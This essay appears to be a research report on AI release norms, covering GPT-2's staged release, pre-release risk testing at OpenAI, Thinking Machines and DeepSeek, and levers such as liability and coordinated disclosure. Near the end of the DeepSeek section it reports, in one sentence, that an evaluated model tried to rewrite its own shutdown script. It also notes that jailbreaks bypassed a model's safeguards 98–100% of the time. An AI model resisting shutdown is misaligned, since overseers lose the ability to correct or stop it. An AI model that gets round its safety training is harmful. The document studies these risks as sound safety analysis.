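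One commenter on LessWrong called the gesture purely symbolic and suspected that Leahy had responded to attention from important people. But Leahy had not changed his mind even after an hour with the best-known lab in the dispute, which counts against that suspicion. The commenter's better point was that Leahy would probably have published out of spite if everyone had insulted him. OpenAI and Shlegeris persuaded him by treating him seriously, an approach that takes time and works only on people who announce their plans first. Shlegeris later confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy if Leahy had not gone public.

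### The copy that two students published

In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models before, published their copy of the full GPT-2. This was within days of the third stage of OpenAI's release and more than two months before the last. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, put the cost of the computing at about $50,000 and reported results similar to OpenAI's on most tests.

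They gave two reasons for publishing. First, OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to reproduce, and two beginners had just reproduced it. Second, they thought that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so defenders needed them. They cared about misuse and used the same kind of reasoning as OpenAI, but reached the opposite conclusion. Their experience of OpenAI also differed from Leahy's. They wrote that they had tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions, without success.

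The students started from the code for Grover, a similar model built at Ai2 and the University of Washington. Grover's makers had themselves adopted staged release and held back their largest versions, but their published code still made it easier for someone else to copy GPT-2. Google supplied the chips for this copy as well as for Leahy's, and its expectation that researchers would share their results worked against the new norm. (Gokaslan and Cohen were careful to say that Google's help did not imply agreement with them.)

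For a time, other developers did hold back their models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and none had yet published a full-sized copy. Hugging Face decided against releasing the large version of a conversational model, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. Companies may have other reasons to withhold their best models, but Hugging Face openly discussed the ethics, and nobody could have forced it to follow OpenAI's example.

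A norm of this kind fails as soon as one capable group rejects it. If n groups can each build the model, and each has an independent probability p of publishing, then the chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If six groups decide independently and each has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one copy becomes public is 47%. With twenty groups, it is 88%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, in which the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the consequences. In this case, the working copy became public and only a copy that barely worked stayed private.

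The number of groups also grows as training becomes cheaper. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who put the original cost of training GPT-2 at about $43,000 and in January 2026 trained a slightly better model for about $73. A norm among researchers can therefore keep a given level of ability private only for a while. That period should be longer for today's strongest models, since few organisations can afford to build one. But those organisations are mostly companies, and the people who decide whether to publish are not students whom another researcher can persuade.

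In 2024, Jack Clark, who had by then helped found Anthropic, compared forecasting AI risks to trading, where someone can be right about the market and still be ruined by bad timing (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). GPT-2 did little visible harm, which may have made the next warning less persuasive. But Leahy's argument never depended on GPT-2 being dangerous, because he wanted researchers to practise on a model that wasn't.

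### Attempts to write a norm down

OpenAI hoped for agreement beyond the company, and it worked with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups. The Partnership's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* describes several alternatives to publishing everything at once. A lab can release a model in stages, announce a fixed release date, wait until another group is about to publish something similar, or set a date to reconsider.

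The same page describes ways such caution can go wrong, two of which bear directly on why labs release or withhold models. A company might present a restrictive policy as responsible when it wants to protect its intellectual property. And a talented young researcher might choose an employer that doesn't review risky work, because publishing freely is better for a career. Labs that do review it would then lose recruits, which would push labs towards openness even if most researchers wanted more caution.

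After two years of meetings, Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations. Under these, researchers would discuss the possible consequences of their work in their papers, research leaders would consider harms earlier and praise those who find them, and conferences would set up a separate review for risky papers. The paper acknowledged that the field had reached no consensus. Some of the researchers consulted thought the consequences were not their responsibility, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do.

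By 2026 the Partnership on AI had largely shifted its attention away from publication norms. Its page on the subject still calls the accompanying resources "works-in-progress", and its recent reports deal mostly with AI agents, outside checks on companies, and what happens after release. Its *Deployment Guidance*, first published in 2023, addresses companies that provide large models instead of researchers who write papers, which is a sensible change if companies make the decisions. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) describes the Partnership's latest study of 13 providers, including OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The study found that much more is known about how people use these models than about how often the models cause harm or serious incidents. This is a problem for staged release, which depends on learning from one stage before starting the next.

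NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, could set requirements rather than just make recommendations, because researchers need it to accept their papers. In 2020 it required every submission to include a statement on the work's broader impact. The next year it replaced the statement with a checklist that also covered reproducibility and research ethics. The 2025 checklist asked authors who were releasing high-risk models, such as language models, to describe their safeguards, though they could answer no if they explained why. NeurIPS has therefore made thinking about release a routine part of submitting a paper, but it has not required anyone to delay a release. A lab can also bypass conferences by uploading its weights and announcing them in a blog post.

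Stanford's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that outside auditors examine models during a staged release, and that a neutral board choose who gets early access. When the lab chooses, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, auditors may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results. In May 2022, Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford called for community norms on releasing large models and proposed a review board to advise developers on researchers' requests for access. No such board governs the field. The Stanford group became better known for scoring companies on how much they disclose, and DeepSeek and Meta now review releases through their own internal bodies.

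Staged release did not become standard practice either. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found that staged release was still disputed and that its stages had no agreed length, although serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Meta's LLaMA also leaked the next year. In both cases, the leak ended the stage before anyone could decide whether the model was ready.

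### What researchers think about caution

The best survey evidence on researchers' views of release comes from autumn 2019, during the GPT-2 dispute, when Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues collected 524 responses from about 17% of the researchers they had invited. A strong majority favoured reviewing research for harm before publication, so caution was not just OpenAI's preference. But people who care about ethics may have been more likely to reply, and it is easier to approve of review than to delay one's own paper. Surveys of open-source developers found a similar gap between endorsing openness and being motivated by it.

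Later surveys have covered release in less detail. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues collected forecasts from 2,778 AI researchers, the largest such group at the time, and found broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority. A researcher can want more safety research and still favour open weights, since outsiders need models to study. Comparing the two surveys therefore cannot show whether support for holding models back has grown. In a useful new survey, researchers at open and closed labs would see test results for a specific model and say whether they would publish its weights.

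Employees' actions in 2026 are more revealing. On 28 July, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Outside groups seem to have organised the letter, since Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* credits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Still, the signatories backed a request that could slow their own employers.

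The letter is about how fast companies develop AI, so it does not show what the signatories think of open weights, but it does suggest how they thought caution could spread. Leahy had hoped in 2019 that researchers would come to trust one another and wait. The signatories instead asked for government help, perhaps because they doubted that any one lab could slow down while its competitors carried on.

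In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. These employees were much more cautious than OpenAI had been with GPT-2, because even hosted access with the provider's safeguards seemed too dangerous to them.

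The companies' replies did not reject these concerns. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal did not make it safe. Keeping a model off the market for long would cost either company a great deal of revenue, so if one did this because its staff objected, norms would explain the decision better than strategy. The report doesn't establish that this has happened. Managers may also be cautious because they share the same fears or worry about a costly accident.

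The employees' doubts are good evidence that researcher norms can weigh against a release, but they almost certainly didn't cause the two companies' policy of keeping their best weights private, because that policy is years older. Similar doubts among staff at Moonshot or DeepSeek would be a harder test of whether norms influence release decisions, because those researchers would be asking their employer to stop releasing its weights.

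## Why open-weight labs began testing before release

A lab that publishes weights can still act on researchers' worries about misuse by testing each model first and withholding the dangerous ones. Three labs have described how they do this: OpenAI in August 2025, Thinking Machines in July 2026 and DeepSeek in December 2026. Researchers and outside safety groups clearly shaped the methods. It is harder to show that they persuaded the labs to adopt those methods, because a lab gives up much less by testing a model than by withholding it, and neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines got a result that prevented release.

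### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI's researchers tested worst-case risks by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes the test and came out the same day as the model.

For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web while it practised. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and the training strengthens whatever scored well. For cybersecurity, the model practised capture-the-flag challenges in an environment where it could write and run code. (In these exercises, players break into a prepared computer system to find a hidden piece of text.)

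The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. For both dangers, o3 was itself below "High", the level at which OpenAI's internal rules call for much stronger safeguards. The researchers also compared the retrained model with other open-weight models and concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them.

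The comparison with o3 is about how dangerous the model is. Judging how much danger its release adds requires the comparison with open models, because a model well below "High" could still add a good deal of danger if nothing similar was available to download.

The result against o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI's researchers were at least as good at retraining the model as any later misuser will be. That was a fair assumption in 2025, when few groups had comparable staff and computing power. It weakens over time because the weights remain available while training methods improve. The test also covered only biology and cybersecurity, so it could not show whether someone might retrain gpt-oss to manipulate people on a large scale.

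The researchers wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". Because the results were favourable, it is unclear what unfavourable ones would have changed. They also hoped that other labs would use their method, which is how one would expect a scientific norm to spread.

### Thinking Machines' questions about the model and the world

Thinking Machines did its own worst-case fine-tuning study a year later, for Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. Nobody has documented that it took the idea from OpenAI's gpt-oss test. The two companies might share some habits, since Thinking Machines' founder, Mira Murati, had been OpenAI's chief technology officer, but she left before that test.

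According to Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company considers which harmful tasks a model can complete, how accessible it is, what happens if someone removes its guardrails, and whether the rest of society is ready. For example, a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous to an organisation that can patch its systems early or catch an attack in progress. The company therefore treats the danger of a release as something that can fall over time, even if the model stays the same.

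Inkling was not among the most capable models in the world, so the company mainly asked whether publishing it would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company thought that similar abilities would not rule this out, because Inkling accepts images and audio and is easy to customise, and either feature could make a harmful ability easier to use.

The company's internal tests had three parts. The first measured what the model knew about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second used a broad range of harmful requests, including some in which the model could operate tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, image and audio form. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would look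 perfectly safe. On all three parts, both models performed much like other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. The safety research group FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and weapons, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines concluded from these results and its fine-tuning study that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

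Thinking Machines describes a staged release for more dangerous models. Defenders need capable models to prepare for attacks, but wider access also gives more people a chance to misuse them. Intermediate stages could include a monitored API, access for vetted defenders, and hosted fine-tuning, in which customers retrain a model without receiving its weights. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. If defenders use a hosted model to find and fix flaws, publishing the weights later should do less harm. The company also wants to move through the stages quickly, before newer models make the defenders' lessons out of date.

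This is a better reason for a staged release than OpenAI had for the last stage of GPT-2, because the delay is supposed to reduce the danger. But Thinking Machines still decides how much evidence is enough. It also sells hosted fine-tuning, through a service called Tinker, and would continue to earn money from a model that stayed at that stage, so its caution with its strongest models could be profitable even if it is sincere.

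### DeepSeek's two approvals and three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, meaning the risk that a very capable model causes harm on a large scale. DeepSeek now approves hosted access and open weights separately, so a model that is safe enough for its website may not be safe enough to download. The policy covers four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks
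- chemical and biological threats
- harmful manipulation, such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale
- loss of control, which 赵 describes as people no longer being able to reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest model anyone can download and with leading models that other companies offer only through hosted access. It then places the model in one of three tiers for each area.

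| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest downloadable model, but below leading hosted models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading hosted models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

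A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 50 on a test of biological threats and 60 on a test of cyberattacks, while the best hosted model scores 70 and 75. A new model that scored 45 in biology and 78 in cyberattacks would be rated L1 for biology and L3 for cyberattacks. ChinaTechNews reports that an L3 rating in any area triggers the strictest conditions. Averaging the two scores could hide the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

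DeepSeek also has to test every candidate for open release without the filters it runs on its own servers. This test is weaker than OpenAI's because it leaves in place the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which a misuser can also remove. That training may offer little protection. In May, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers could get past the safeguards built into DeepSeek's V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. One publicly available technique dated from the previous model and still worked unchanged.

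For L2 models, DeepSeek gives priority to safeguards that continue to work after release, though there may be few of them. One might be removing specialised dangerous knowledge from the training data, but Thinking Machines calls this an active research question, not an established solution. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程茜, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also says licences and terms of use will cover the harms in its policy. Yet ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek will keep using the MIT licence, which does not forbid harmful uses. A prohibition would hardly deter a determined attacker, but it could give DeepSeek grounds to act against a business that violated it.

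To estimate the risk that remains, DeepSeek's staff record how likely and how severe each harm would be, how uncertain they are and why, and how much risk the release would add, by itself and together with other releases. Estimating the added risk both ways could correct the weakness in OpenAI's step-by-step comparisons for GPT-2. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

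The ethics committee has a chair and two vice-chairs, and it can invite outside experts. The staff who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. This should make it easier for evaluators to report a bad result, though both groups still work for the same company.

### What prompted DeepSeek to write a policy

DeepSeek's policy opens by saying that a growing body of research suggests the most advanced models may be able to cause systemic harm, as quoted in 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). This motive is documented but general, and it doesn't explain why DeepSeek acted in December 2026 rather than a year earlier.

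DeepSeek's interest in testing is older than the policy. In December 2024 it joined sixteen other Chinese companies in signing a set of safety commitments, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as similar to the promises AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. The signatories agreed to look for severe threats by trying to provoke their models into harmful behaviour. Chow reports in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* that a source later told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had evaluated its models internally for such dangers. Chow adds that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not publish their findings. DeepSeek seems to have been testing already, so we have to explain why it started disclosing its methods and set formal conditions on releases.

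#### The part played by Concordia AI

The clearest outside influence is Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Safety researchers therefore influenced what the policy contains, and they may have made it easier to adopt, because DeepSeek did not have to invent all the categories. But the reference does not prove that Concordia AI persuaded DeepSeek to write a policy, because a company that had already decided to write one would also look for existing ones to borrow from.

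DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate an updated version of V4 Pro. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, that DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, and that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. This is a good arrangement, although Concordia sells advice to AI companies and so has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

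Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that testing found the model safer than the previous version, but that people could still get around its protections and cybersecurity was a particular concern. Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that Concordia AI also found the model's dangerous abilities to be below those of the leading open and closed models in all five areas it tested.

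Concordia AI published its evaluation in late November, about a week before DeepSeek published its policy. Both probably followed from an earlier decision to be more open about risk. DeepSeek must have ordered the evaluation well before it appeared, and a company is unlikely to write a 12-page policy and set up a committee within a week. The findings, which included the model's attempts to rewrite its own shutdown script, therefore probably didn't prompt the policy. The evaluation also came too late to affect the model's launch, because V4 Pro's full version had been online since 13 August, according to 中财网's *DeepSeek V4-Pro能力全球第二 Harness协同释放性价比* (2026).

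FAR.AI's test in May is a somewhat more plausible cause, because it left DeepSeek time to respond. V4 Pro did become safer between the two evaluations. But nothing on record connects that improvement to FAR.AI, and a lab may improve its safety training for many reasons.

#### Governments in Beijing, Brussels and Washington

Chinese regulators had given DeepSeek several reasons to prepare. Chow reported that Beijing was promoting awareness of frontier risks among AI companies. In September 2025, Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies issued a second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers the misuse of open models and loss of control. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that experts from Alibaba and Huawei helped develop it, and suggests that it may become a basis for future policy. Government encouragement and expert persuasion are hard to separate because many of the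 same people take part in both.

DeepSeek's ethics committee may have a more specific legal origin. Since December 2023, Chinese rules on ethics in science and technology have required organisations that do sensitive AI research to set up a committee of at least seven people. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size and nearly the same name. DeepSeek may therefore have needed such a committee even if it had never planned to restrict its weights. However, giving the committee the power to refuse a release goes further than just having one.

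The EU's rules could also have influenced the policy. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce those risks, even if the weights are open. DeepSeek also uses the term "systemic risk", and its four risk areas are almost identical to those in the EU's guidance. A policy like this would help it show European customers and regulators what it does about risk. But DeepSeek could have taken the categories from another company's framework, and it cites research, not European law, as its reason. The similarity is good evidence that the EU's ideas have spread, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek acted because of the threat of enforcement.

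The EU's new duties took effect three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss, probably by coincidence. OpenAI had been planning the release since March, and it assessed the model's dangers using its own rating system, which predated the duties.

American pressure on Chinese labs was intense in the summer of 2026. In June, *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS, described advanced Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat to national security and noted that its developers released such systems with open weights. The White House floated its ban in July. DeepSeek had reason to look responsible, but it published its policy months later, after Washington had dropped the ban. Some of the foreign distrust also concerned how DeepSeek's app handled data, which testing for dangerous abilities cannot fix. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* attributes restrictions on government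 devices in Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea to this concern.

#### Customers, investors and staff

Businesses that run DeepSeek's models on their own computers have to supply any additional safeguards themselves, so test results are useful to them. DeepSeek has promised to list the risks it evaluated, summarise the results and give its reasons for the release in each future model card, the document that describes a model. There is no public evidence that these businesses demanded this.

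Investors may also have asked for the policy. Two weeks before it came out, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that 31 backers of DeepSeek's funding had emerged and that Liang Wenfeng still controlled the company. (Yicai also published 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.) A new investor would want to know whether a dangerous release could bring lawsuits or a government ban. But nobody has reported that investors requested a policy, and Liang's control means he could probably have refused.

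Testing before release also suits DeepSeek because its founder thinks openness keeps the staff together. The company still says it is committed to open weights and does not regard openness itself as a risk. Employees who want to publish can accept extra tests more easily than keeping the flagship model closed. No account from inside DeepSeek describes employees asking for more caution, though testing would be a sensible compromise if some had.

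The evidence best supports a combination of influences. Safety experts gave DeepSeek some of the concepts and a way to test its models, while governments and potential customers gave it more reason to use both. It is unknown which influence was decisive.

### How many labs publish their tests

No organisation appears to keep a current count of open-weight releases with published tests for dangerous abilities. Such a count would have to separate tests of harmful language from tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a weapon. It should also record whether the lab tested a retrained version, and whether it published the results before, with or after the weights. OpenAI published its gpt-oss study on the day of release. Thinking Machines wrote about its approach after Inkling was out, and Meta's full evaluation report on Muse Spark Open was also due after the weights.

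DeepSeek was among the labs that published little. The AI Agent Index's *DeepSeek-V3* entry, on a model from December 2024, lists the company's safety policies as "unknown". A year later, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scored the company zero for disclosing how it acquired its training data. DeepSeek now says that its model cards will describe that data, a promise outsiders will soon be able to check.

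Chow's description of Chinese companies also applied to DeepSeek's competitors. *Red Lines* counts at least seven Chinese developers with powerful models, so one company's practice is weak evidence about the rest. MiniMax has promised to test M4 before publishing its weights, but similar rules at Alibaba and Moonshot would be more informative, because their open models have been among the most capable. If they adopted such rules within months, that would suggest the practice was spreading, though they might be copying a successful competitor, as several Chinese labs did when they first opened their models.

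### Whether DeepSeek's policy will bind it

A company can ignore a policy it wrote for itself. 刘 doubts whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. This objection is stronger for DeepSeek because its policy is an internal framework, its committee members come from the company's own teams, and one person controls the company.

Voluntary rules can sometimes lead a company to delay training for safety, even when no law specifically requires it. 刘 also reports that OpenAI paused the training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to allow more time for safeguards. However, both companies keep their best weights private, and a delay of some weeks is easier to accept than giving up an open release altogether.

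Publishing a policy also makes it easier to notice when a company breaks it. Anyone can see if a future DeepSeek model card lacks the promised statement. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous can cite a rule the company has already accepted instead of relying on personal conviction. A researcher norm can therefore gain some influence inside a firm, provided that managers expect consequences for ignoring the rule.

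Much of DeepSeek's policy cannot be checked from outside. The company relies on expert judgment, not fixed numerical limits, to decide where its red lines are and how large a safety margin must be. It has not promised to publish the full analysis behind a margin. For an L2 model, it must consider a staged release but need not carry one out. Two honest reviewers could reach different decisions from the same test results, and outsiders would have little basis for saying which one had followed the policy.

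The internal record could be useful later, for example to a court or regulator investigating an accident. It would be more useful if an outside group could read it before the release, even if the group had to keep it confidential. DeepSeek can invite outside experts, which would allow this, but the company decides when they are necessary.

The policy might also bind DeepSeek less than its wording suggests, because the top tiers apply only to models that match strong rivals. If Techkoll's summary of Concordia AI's findings is right, V4 Pro would probably have been an L1 model. DeepSeek could then have published it after a standard assessment, without the committee's approval, even though people could still get around its safeguards. One argument for allowing this is that a misuser could get more help from another downloadable model. But V4 Pro is also popular and cheap to use. Asking about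 accessibility, as Thinking Machines does, would take that into account, unlike comparing abilities alone.

The most important parts of the policy are untested. DeepSeek has not announced an L2 or L3 rating for any model, and the committee has not publicly refused a release. 程 questions whether the company will keep testing models without guardrails, how it will measure a safety margin, and whether it can respond in time to signs of danger after a release. DeepSeek plans to monitor public reports and research about its models, but responding to a serious danger would be especially hard because the company could change only its hosted service and future releases.

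## What each explanation implies for spreading staged release and testing

DeepSeek adopted its release policy voluntarily and is free to drop it. 赵 reports that by 4 December, a day after publishing the summary, the company had taken the file off its website, though it may only be revising the text. Other developers have loosened their promises. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to AI companies' safety frameworks, records one developer that replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models and said so in its change log. xAI had set a numerical limit on how often its model could be dishonest in a test, but replaced it with a general judgement about whether risks are acceptable.

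The kind of influence that will get labs to adopt staged release and pre-release evaluation, and to keep using them, depends on why labs publish weights.

### If researcher norms drive release

If researchers' convictions decide what a lab publishes, caution spreads when researchers come to expect it of one another. Conference rules have a weak record of encouraging this. NeurIPS got authors to write about possible harms but didn't get anyone to delay a release. Biology journals went further in the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons. A group of journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and take outside advice on them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, think this may have helped even without legal force. A similar agreement may not work as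 well for AI, because a lab can upload its weights without anyone's approval, while a biologist usually needs a journal.

In 2009 the psychologist Alison Antes and colleagues reviewed 26 evaluations of ethics teaching in the sciences and found only modest benefits overall.

Respected examples have done better, at least at spreading methods. GPT-2's staged release persuaded several groups to hold back releases for a time. OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning test has since influenced written guidance in China. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example and calls such tests a necessary step before an open release. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Zhipu, a lab that competes with OpenAI.

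Appeals to founders have a poor record when they call for a large sacrifice. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, and no leading lab announced a pause. Testing a model before publishing it is a much smaller sacrifice for a founder, so a request to do that might fare better.

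### If firm strategy drives release

If labs publish weights because it is profitable, outsiders who want staged release and testing have to change the financial incentives. Liability would do this by making labs compensate people harmed by their models. The American aircraft maker Cessna stopped building small piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. It resumed production after Congress limited claims over older aircraft in 1994. Liability can change what a firm sells, but Cessna responded by withdrawing products, and a lab might respond by closing its models.

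It is also uncertain who would pay if someone modified released weights to cause harm. Tse and colleagues regard responsibility in such cases as unsettled. The EU's code of practice partly answers the question by giving a company that significantly changes a model's capabilities the duties of its provider. This would cover a business that adapts a model carelessly, but is unlikely to reach a criminal who adapts one in secret.

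Governments can also reward caution. Hedlin proposes that US agencies give preference to secure American open-weight models when they need to run a model themselves. He also wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American labs whose open models meet set performance and safety standards, and to pay only on delivery. A similar promise worked for vaccines. From 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation offered $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries, and more than 150 million children had received them by 2020. But those vaccines were already in late-stage development, and nobody yet knows how to build safeguards that reliably survive fine-tuning.

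A licensing system would require a lab to get government permission before releasing a powerful model. The best-known success of such a system is the US Food and Drug Administration's refusal to approve thalidomide in the early 1960s. Its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of safety, and the United States largely escaped the birth defects the drug caused in the more than 40 other countries where companies sold it. National regulators can keep most of a drug out of their country, but anyone can download weights published abroad. Bostrom and colleagues argue that national laws in general have this weakness, because the country that judges an action most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

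Cheaper shared testing requires less of governments. Since 1997, the European programme Euro NCAP has crash-tested cars and published star ratings that buyers can compare. One of the first cars it tested, the Rover 100, earned a single star, and Rover soon stopped making it. AI has no equally simple rating. But DeepSeek's policy draws on red-line categories that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had already published, which suggests that labs will use shared safety work when it is available.

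Hosting platforms could refuse to distribute a model that is submitted without test results. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on offensive forum posts, but people who already had the files kept them. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. A platform's rules should still matter to a company that releases weights to win developers, because it wants its model to be easy to find.

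### If norms act through hiring

If labs publish to please their researchers, researchers can ask for testing as a condition of staying. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The staff won these concessions when AI researchers were very hard to replace, but Google dropped the weapons promise in February 2025, less than seven years later.

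Staff can also use their power against caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Those employees may have had good reasons, but a board that wanted to stop a release would have to consider that staff might threaten to leave again.

Researchers will have less of this leverage if Liang Wenfeng is right that the shortage of AI talent is ending. Those who want testing should therefore ask now for arrangements that managers would find awkward to reverse, such as a contract with an outside evaluator or a right to report a bad result to the board. A general promise is easier to get, but managers can also withdraw it more easily, as happened at Google.

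### What AI labs can learn from software flaws

Computer security has a long-established norm about when to publish something dangerous. In the 1990s, some researchers published software flaws as soon as they found them, because software makers often ignored private warnings. The makers complained that this helped attackers. Under the compromise, called coordinated disclosure, the researcher warns the maker privately and allows a fixed time for repairs before publishing the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University adopted a 45-day limit in 2000, and Google's Project Zero has used 90 days since 2014. By mid-2019, Google reported that makers had fixed about 96% of Project Zero's discoveries before publication. They would have fixed some of these flaws anyway, but a public deadline gave them a strong commercial reason to hurry.

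Coordinated disclosure began as a norm among researchers and lasted partly because ignoring it embarrassed companies in front of their customers. It also satisfied people who believed in openness, since the information eventually became public.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. As EFF objected over GPT-2, nobody can patch society the way a company patches a program. Security researchers also use the threat of publication to make a company act, whereas an AI lab decides when to publish its own product. The comparison works best for cybersecurity, where a lab could give its model to the maintainers of important software for 90 days so they could find and fix flaws with it before the lab published the weights. A 90-day delay would achieve much less for biological risks.

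### Why partial agreement may fail

All these levers will influence some labs but not others. Bostrom and colleagues explain why that may not be enough. They imagine several agents who all want the common good and can each take an action that affects everyone. Each agent estimates the action's value with some random error, and acts if it judges the action worthwhile. If the action is in fact harmful, the average judgement will probably be right, but the most optimistic agent may still think the action beneficial and take it. They call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of n independent agents has probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as it was for the copies of GPT-2.

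Suppose ten labs can each build the same dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. There is then a 65% chance that at least one does. To bring this down to about 10%, each lab would have to reduce its own chance to about 1%. An agreement that only some of them join falls well short:

| Labs that cut their chance to 1% | Labs still at 10% | Chance of at least one wrongful release |
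|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 65% |
| 5 | 5 | 44% |
| 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 1 | 18% |
| 10 | 0 | 10% |

Partial agreement reduces the danger in this example. But if the one lab outside the agreement has a 50% chance of publishing, the total chance of publication is 54%, however sincere the other nine are. Persuading the least careful lab therefore reduces the danger more than making careful labs slightly more careful.

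*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the result depends on agents not adjusting for being one of many. A lab that is alone in thinking a model safe should ask what the others have noticed. Bostrom and colleagues agree that such reasoning helps. In one of their examples, a lone agent should act if it estimates the action's value at anything above zero, one of two agents should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and one of four should require 1, which is as large as a typical error. This remedy needs no treaty, but the agents must care about the common good. If strategy drives release, a lab that knows it is unusually optimistic may publish anyway, because being the only one to publish is profitable.

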